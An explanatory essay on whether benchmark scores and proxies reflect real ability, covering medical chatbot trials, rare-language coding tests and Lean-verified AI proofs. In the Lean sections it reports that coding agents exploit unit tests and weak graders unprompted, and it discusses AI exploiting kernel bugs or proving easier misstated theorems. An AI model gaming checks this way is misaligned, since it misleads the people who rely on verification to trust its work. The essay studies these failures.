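Recent checks suggest that rankings still carry over fairly well, though not among systems with similar scores. *HardMTBench* (2026) compared 22 translation systems on general texts and on texts that require specialist knowledge. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.68 to 0.91, depending on the language direction and the scoring method (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship). Most of the changes in rank were in the middle of the table. On the specialist texts, one system ranked in the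 middle by one automatic score and near the top by another, so part of the disagreement comes from the scoring.

Many differences in rank are too small to be meaningful even on the original test. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, ranks 39 models. On question answering, only 2 of the 38 pairs of adjacent models had error margins that did not overlap, and 16 models were statistically tied for first place. This is a strict standard, since two scores can differ reliably even when their margins overlap a little. Still, a buyer could reasonably choose among those 16 on price. Most benchmark papers don't give readers enough information to judge this. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 of them in which only 16% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

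### What a fixed test cannot guarantee

All these checks used new questions fairly similar to the old ones. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that a fixed test can't show how a model will do once the distribution of questions shifts. They hold that in human life the distribution always shifts, because life is non-ergodic, meaning roughly that averages needn't describe how any single history turns out.

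They illustrate the idea with a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Average wealth across many players grows by 5% a round, but a typical player loses about 5% a round because $\sqrt{1.5\times0.6}\approx0.95$.

The best evidence for the sceptics comes from programming. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 80 problems in languages that hardly anyone uses, such as Whitespace, where only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. The models had the full documentation. The top models solved all 80 problems in Python, but the best result in any of the rare languages was nine problems (11.2%), with up to five attempts at each and error messages between attempts. No model solved any problems in Whitespace. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised scores by an average of 0.8 points.

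A perfect score in Python doesn't show that a model can write the same programs in an unfamiliar language. It's less clear how much of the drop comes from unfamiliarity, because the inventors of these languages made them awkward on purpose, and a good Python programmer would struggle with them too. The models also had to write the programs directly, whereas an agent with its own computer might write a tool to translate Python into the rare language. The newest models tested date from early 2026, so current ones may do better.

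The general argument shows only that a test score can't guarantee performance under changed conditions, which is also true of a person's exam results or work record. Experiments are needed to find out how much performance drops, and after what kind of change. On ImageNet, a small change lowered every score by a predictable amount, while the change from Python to Whitespace lowered scores to zero. Landgrebe and Smith themselves concede that a capability may still be present when a compromised benchmark can't establish it.

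They expect models to fail tests whose questions are kept out of training and constantly renewed. The rebuilt mathematics test was a modest trial of this, and every model solved some of the new problems. Renewing the questions doesn't fully solve the problem, though. Some researchers have proposed dynamic benchmarks, which alternate between training models and collecting questions the models get wrong. Hardt's group has proved that progress on such benchmarks can stall after a few rounds, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*.

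### The Oxford trial

A model's own score can be a poor guide to whether people benefit from using it, as a medical trial from the University of Oxford shows. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 adults in the UK descriptions of everyday medical problems. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

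Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right action for each, and four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Alone, named a relevant condition | Alone, chose the right action | Mentioned a relevant condition when talking to participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
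| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition and chose the right action about as often. With 600 answers per group, the margin of error for a difference between two groups is nearly 6 percentage points, so the trial could have missed a small benefit or harm in the choice of action.

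Information got lost in both directions between participants and models. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out relevant details, and the models did not always ask for them. The models also gave inconsistent advice. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

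When a model suggested the right condition, people often didn't adopt it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 39% were correct, so participants did only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

Improving the models' medical knowledge alone might not have helped participants much. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but participants named one in at most 34.5%. Assuming participants named a relevant condition only when the model had mentioned it, they adopted a correct suggestion about half the time. At that rate, a model that always mentioned a relevant condition would have brought them to about 50%, roughly level with the control group.

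### Did the exam measure the right thing?

The models' high scores in this trial didn't measure how well they helped patients. Nobody had gamed the test, and the models' answers were mostly right. The scenarios were new, so the models couldn't have memorised them. A test has construct validity if it measures the ability people take it to measure. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies this idea from psychological testing to machine learning.

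Medical licensing exams show how a test's validity can depend on who takes it. A human candidate who passes has usually also spent years learning to question patients, so a pass is a fair sign of that skill too, but a language model can pass without it. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) comments that a licensing score certifies recall on structured questions, not safe reasoning with a patient who leaves out information.

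Bean and colleagues tested this with 236 exam questions about the conditions in their scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of that model's users got the corresponding scenario right. Across models and scenarios, exam scores were largely uncorrelated with users' results.

The researchers also tried replacing the people with simulated patients, a cheaper way to test a conversation, but this did not work well either. GPT-4o, playing the participants, named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and its results for each scenario had no detectable relationship with those of real people. This is also a reason to be cautious about the exact rates in the studies that trained chatbots on simulated users.

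### Newer models and other users

The participants talked to the models in the autumn of 2024, and models have become much better at medicine since. In a different study from 2026, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 beat two specialised products for clinicians on every test, including one in which clinicians rated answers to real questions, according to CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study*. These results support ranking the three models above the two products, but the study didn't measure whether any patient was better off.

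Models have improved less clearly at deciding how urgently someone needs care. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice*, a 2025 preprint, tested 16 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases. The best of them, o1-mini, was right 78% of the time, and newer models were no better overall. In 2026, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York found that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for medical questions, missed some of the most urgent cases, according to TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy*. But the researchers gave it prepared cases and told it to choose an answer even if it would normally ask questions first, so the study is weak evidence of how well it would do in a conversation.

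Some people do benefit from using a language model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial of 68 students, those with a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. For one rare disease of the blood vessels, the figures were 85% and 0%.

Medical students probably know better than the public which details to give the model and which of its suggestions to take seriously. They also had more to gain from help, because they could hardly recognise the rare disease on their own, whereas the Oxford scenarios described common problems that people could look up. But medical training doesn't guarantee that a model will help. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors with a language model diagnosed only slightly better than doctors without one, and both groups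 did worse than the model alone.

A larger trial with members of the public finished in July 2025, but its results don't seem to have been published. Its registry entry, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* (Huazhong University of Science and Technology), lists 6,360 participants. The trial compares a chatbot with an ordinary internet search. If the two groups are equal in size and each person gives one answer, it could measure the difference between them to within about 2.5 percentage points.

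## Mathematical proofs: a checker that comes close to correctness itself

In the Oxford trial, a model's exam scores poorly predicted how much it helped patients. Checking a mathematical proof avoids this problem because it doesn't involve predicting anything. If every step follows from earlier ones, the theorem is true regardless of who found the proof or what readers think of it. A computer can check every step, and in 2026 AI models solved famous open problems with proofs checked this way.

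### What Lean checks

Mathematicians do much of this checking with Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that every step of a formal proof is checked, down to the basic rules of logic. There are so many steps that people generally leave the checking to a computer.

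To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, someone writes the numbers as $2a$ and $2b$ and gives $a+b$ as half their sum. Lean checks that $2a+2b=2(a+b)$ follows from a rule it has already accepted. It doesn't accept a confident claim that the step is obvious. Proofs can also build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems.

Users of Lean need to trust only its kernel, the small part that checks the finished proof. How the proof was found makes no difference. In *Lean*, a set of lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Freer and Subramanian (2026) consider this design a natural fit for mathematics done with AI.

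Suppose an AI model repeatedly attempts a hard problem, and one attempt in a million is a valid proof while one in a thousand is wrong but convincing. Judges who go by appearance would accept about a thousand wrong proofs for every valid one, and picking the most convincing attempt wouldn't help them. The kernel rejects the wrong ones. After three million attempts, there is a 95% chance that it has accepted a valid proof, and further attempts only raise that chance. A proof has to cover every case, whereas unit tests, which coding agents have learned to exploit, try a program on only a few inputs.

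A model also can't have memorised the solution to an open problem, because no solution is known. This avoids a problem with SWE-bench, where models had seen some of the fixes in training. If a forgotten proof turned up in an old journal, a model that had reproduced it would deserve less credit, but the theorem would still be true.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected with how the prime numbers are distributed. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis states that all its other zeros have a real part of ½. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Anthropic's Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which would take 197 days to read at one line a second without a break.

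On 12 November, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard published four questions to ask about Lean code written by AI, according to KIberblick's German news report *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026). In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, he asks whether the formal statement matches the theorem as people understand it, whether the code compiles, whether the code proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities answered yes to all four in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and certified the proof as correct.

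Many people had helped with the checking. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published his results, with files that let others repeat them, in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The table combines his findings with those in the communities' statement.

| What could go wrong | What the checks found |
|---|---|
| The code proves something easier than the Riemann hypothesis | Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the exact statement in Mathlib |
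| Someone has altered the library the proof relies on | All 8,322 Mathlib files match the official copies byte for byte |
| Part of the code doesn't work | All 175,187 modules compile without errors |
| The proof assumes what it should prove | It uses only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Hidden code interferes with the checking | The checkers read an exported file that holds the proof but can't run anything |
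| A flaw in the kernel lets a false step through | Lean's own kernel and several independently written checkers accept the proof |

The row about axioms covers the simplest way to cheat. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and anyone can add one. A dishonest programmer could declare the Riemann hypothesis an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Lean also lets people write "sorry" in place of a step they haven't proved yet. But Lean can list every assumption a theorem depends on, and for this proof the list contains only the axiom of choice and two standard rules about when things count as equal.

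Alpöge also couldn't have worded the hypothesis to suit his proof, because Mathlib already had a formal statement of it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described that statement more than a year earlier.

### When the kernel is wrong

The kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. Lean accepted it, although it was not a valid proof. The conjecture states that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Nobody has found an exception.

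De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel skipped a check on certain complicated definitions, so a proof could contain an expression that made no sense and still pass. Kiran Gopinathan cut the file down to a short proof of a plain contradiction and reported it on 28 July. The developers had a fix ready an hour later.

The file had also passed nanoda, a checker that another programmer had written independently in a different language. Garrabrant advised checking one proxy with another whose errors are independent, but here both checkers had failed on the same file. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, was sceptical of independent checking. He knew of no case in which it had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed, and he compared storing proofs for a second check to towing a spare car that turns out not to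 work either.

But nanoda had a different bug from the kernel's, and its developers had fixed it about a week before the kernel's bug came to light. The file got through because someone had checked it with an out-of-date version of nanoda. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. The case supports de Moura's advice to use several checkers and keep them up to date, and is a weaker argument against using them at all.

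A rare flaw matters more when the problem is harder. Suppose an AI system exploits a flaw in the kernel once in a billion attempts. If one attempt in a million is a valid proof, about one accepted proof in a thousand will be invalid. If only one attempt in a trillion is valid, nearly all accepted proofs will be invalid. When the statement is false, no valid proof exists, so any accepted proof must exploit a flaw. People most want a certificate for the most famous problems, which also need the best checker.

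The remedy was to prove that a checker is sound. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, introduces con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that everything it accepts makes sense in ordinary set theory. This proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker's code. The compiler that turns the code into a running program could still have faults, so Lean also comes with con-ron, a version written in Rust, which uses a different compiler. Both checkers accepted the Riemann proof. The guarantee depends on set theory being consistent, but nearly all other mathematics depends on a similar assumption.

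Claude wrote con-leche, under close supervision, and also helped find the Riemann proof. This overlap would be worrying if con-leche were the only check, but Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's proof of soundness, and the Riemann proof also passed checkers that Claude didn't write.

It is still unclear whether AI systems will look for such flaws unprompted. Joachim Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, calls the worry theoretical in *Riemann con leche* (2026). He hasn't seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless told to. That is reassuring for now, but coding agents do exploit weaker graders without being asked, and the same models are good at finding bugs.

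### Proving something other than what was meant

Even a flawless kernel only checks a proof against the formal statement it is given, which may not match the intended theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when $n$ is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a version in Lean that looks right to most readers but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and $0^3+0^3=0^3$. This mistake is harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because the kernel can then accept a proof that doesn't establish the intended theorem.

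In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) made such a mistake on purpose. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. His version in effect asks for two primes whose sum minus the target equals zero. But natural numbers in Lean can't be negative, so a subtraction that should give a negative number gives zero instead. For a target of 20, the primes 3 and 3 satisfy the condition, because $6-20$ gives 0. The same pair works for every even number from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks rightly accepted the proof, because the statement it proves is true, but that statement isn't Goldbach's conjecture.

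In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics papers by its AI, which had spent an average of three hours on each result, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. Paper 194 claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper, so the code doesn't verify the proof of the conjecture. Buzzard still calls the corollary an impressive achievement.

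He counts 290 theorems in the release that have Lean code. For around 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said it did. For many of the others, nobody had gone through all four questions when he wrote his post, although he had no reason to expect failures.

OpenAI later withdrew three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This fits the case for formal checking, since a wrong sign normally makes a step fail in Lean. But it is weak statistical evidence, because even if errors were unrelated to whether a paper had code, all three would fall among the papers without code about one time in six.

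Some statements are also too long to check at a glance. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem's statement means, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked all the crucial ones carefully. He considers the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. If a faulty definition had left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and no proof would exist. But a definition that mistakenly added groups to the list would make the theorem weaker, and Lean could still accept a proof of it.

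The same risk applies to plans to use AI to translate all known mathematics into Lean, because one bad definition changes the meaning of every theorem that uses it. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a careful effort but expect a hasty one to do lasting damage.

A Lean proof can also differ from the written paper that goes with it. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up under an external force, and published a Lean version too. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show that the Lean proof doesn't follow the written one. The Lean theorem still holds, but the Lean check doesn't guarantee that the argument in the paper works.

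They also prove that no computer program can reliably translate every mathematical text into Lean without changing its meaning, and that the task is in a precise sense harder than deciding whether any given program will ever stop. This result concerns all possible texts, so experts can still agree on the translation of one short statement, as they did for the Riemann hypothesis, whose definition in Mathlib takes only a couple of lines once the zeta function is defined.

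### Proofs as a proxy for understanding

In September 2026, two months before the Riemann proof, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI models can solve major open problems in many fields, but object to companies treating those problems as a benchmark, because solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

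Solved problems used to be a good proxy for human understanding. Solving a famous problem required new ideas, and other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the proof, until students could learn it from a textbook. Supervisors also gave students problems mainly to develop their skills. AI can supply the solution without any of this, so the number of solved problems can rise while human understanding stays the same. The medallists fear that results will arrive faster than people can absorb them, often without proper credit to earlier work.

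A proof can be verified before anyone understands it. Two days after the Riemann proof was released, KIberblick reported that the Lean community had certified it but that nobody had yet understood it. A week before the release, Benjamin Friedman wrote in Proofs and Prompts that he believes results Lean has verified, but regards this as an appeal to authority because he hasn't convinced himself of them by studying the argument.

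More than 7,200 people signed the declaration within five days. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, did not, but in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) he agrees that mathematics faces a crisis and that people learn from attempting problems. As a boy he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and failed, but in trying he discovered that repeatedly taking differences of successive powers eventually gives a constant. For the squares 1, 4, 9 and 16, the differences are 3, 5 and 7, and the differences of those are both 2.

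Gowers objects that mathematicians don't share one goal. Some solve problems to understand, while others, including him, want to understand mainly to solve problems. He doesn't want a declaration to state that the second group's motives are wrong. This is a fair correction, since for that group a solution is closer to being the goal than a proxy for it. He discloses that OpenAI has given him free and early access to its models but has never paid him.

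In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), M. Levent Doğan agrees that mathematics is about understanding but points out that universities have long rewarded the number of papers instead. He writes that it would be strange to build institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. On his account, mathematicians were already optimising this proxy, and AI has only made the consequences harder to ignore.

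Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind expects the medallists' objections to look weaker over time. Mathematicians routinely use theorems whose proofs they haven't fully understood, and he sees verified machine proofs as similar tools. Determining longitude was once a great scientific challenge, and nobody regrets that satellites now do it.

Nguyen is right that a theorem can be useful before anyone understands its proof. Many published results begin with "assuming the Riemann hypothesis", and those now hold without the assumption. But Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that people can't simply ask for the answers they need, because without understanding they don't know what to ask. If he is right, more answers can't fully replace understanding, even for someone who cares only about applications.

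Lean can't settle which of them is right, because it checks whether a proof is correct, not whether the theorem is valuable. It would accept a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis just as it accepts a proof of $2+2=4$, and a computer could add correct but pointless theorems to a library forever. A company that counted certified theorems would therefore be optimising a proxy for value, even if every theorem was correct.

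In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) looks for a better proxy and proposes that universities give academic credit for a "motivated explanation", as they traditionally have for new proofs. But no kernel can check whether an explanation makes sense to people, so readers would have to judge it. If developers trained models on those judgements, the result could be explanations that merely feel clear, just as training on other ratings has produced answers that merely sound right. A safer measure would be whether students who read an explanation can then solve unfamiliar problems.
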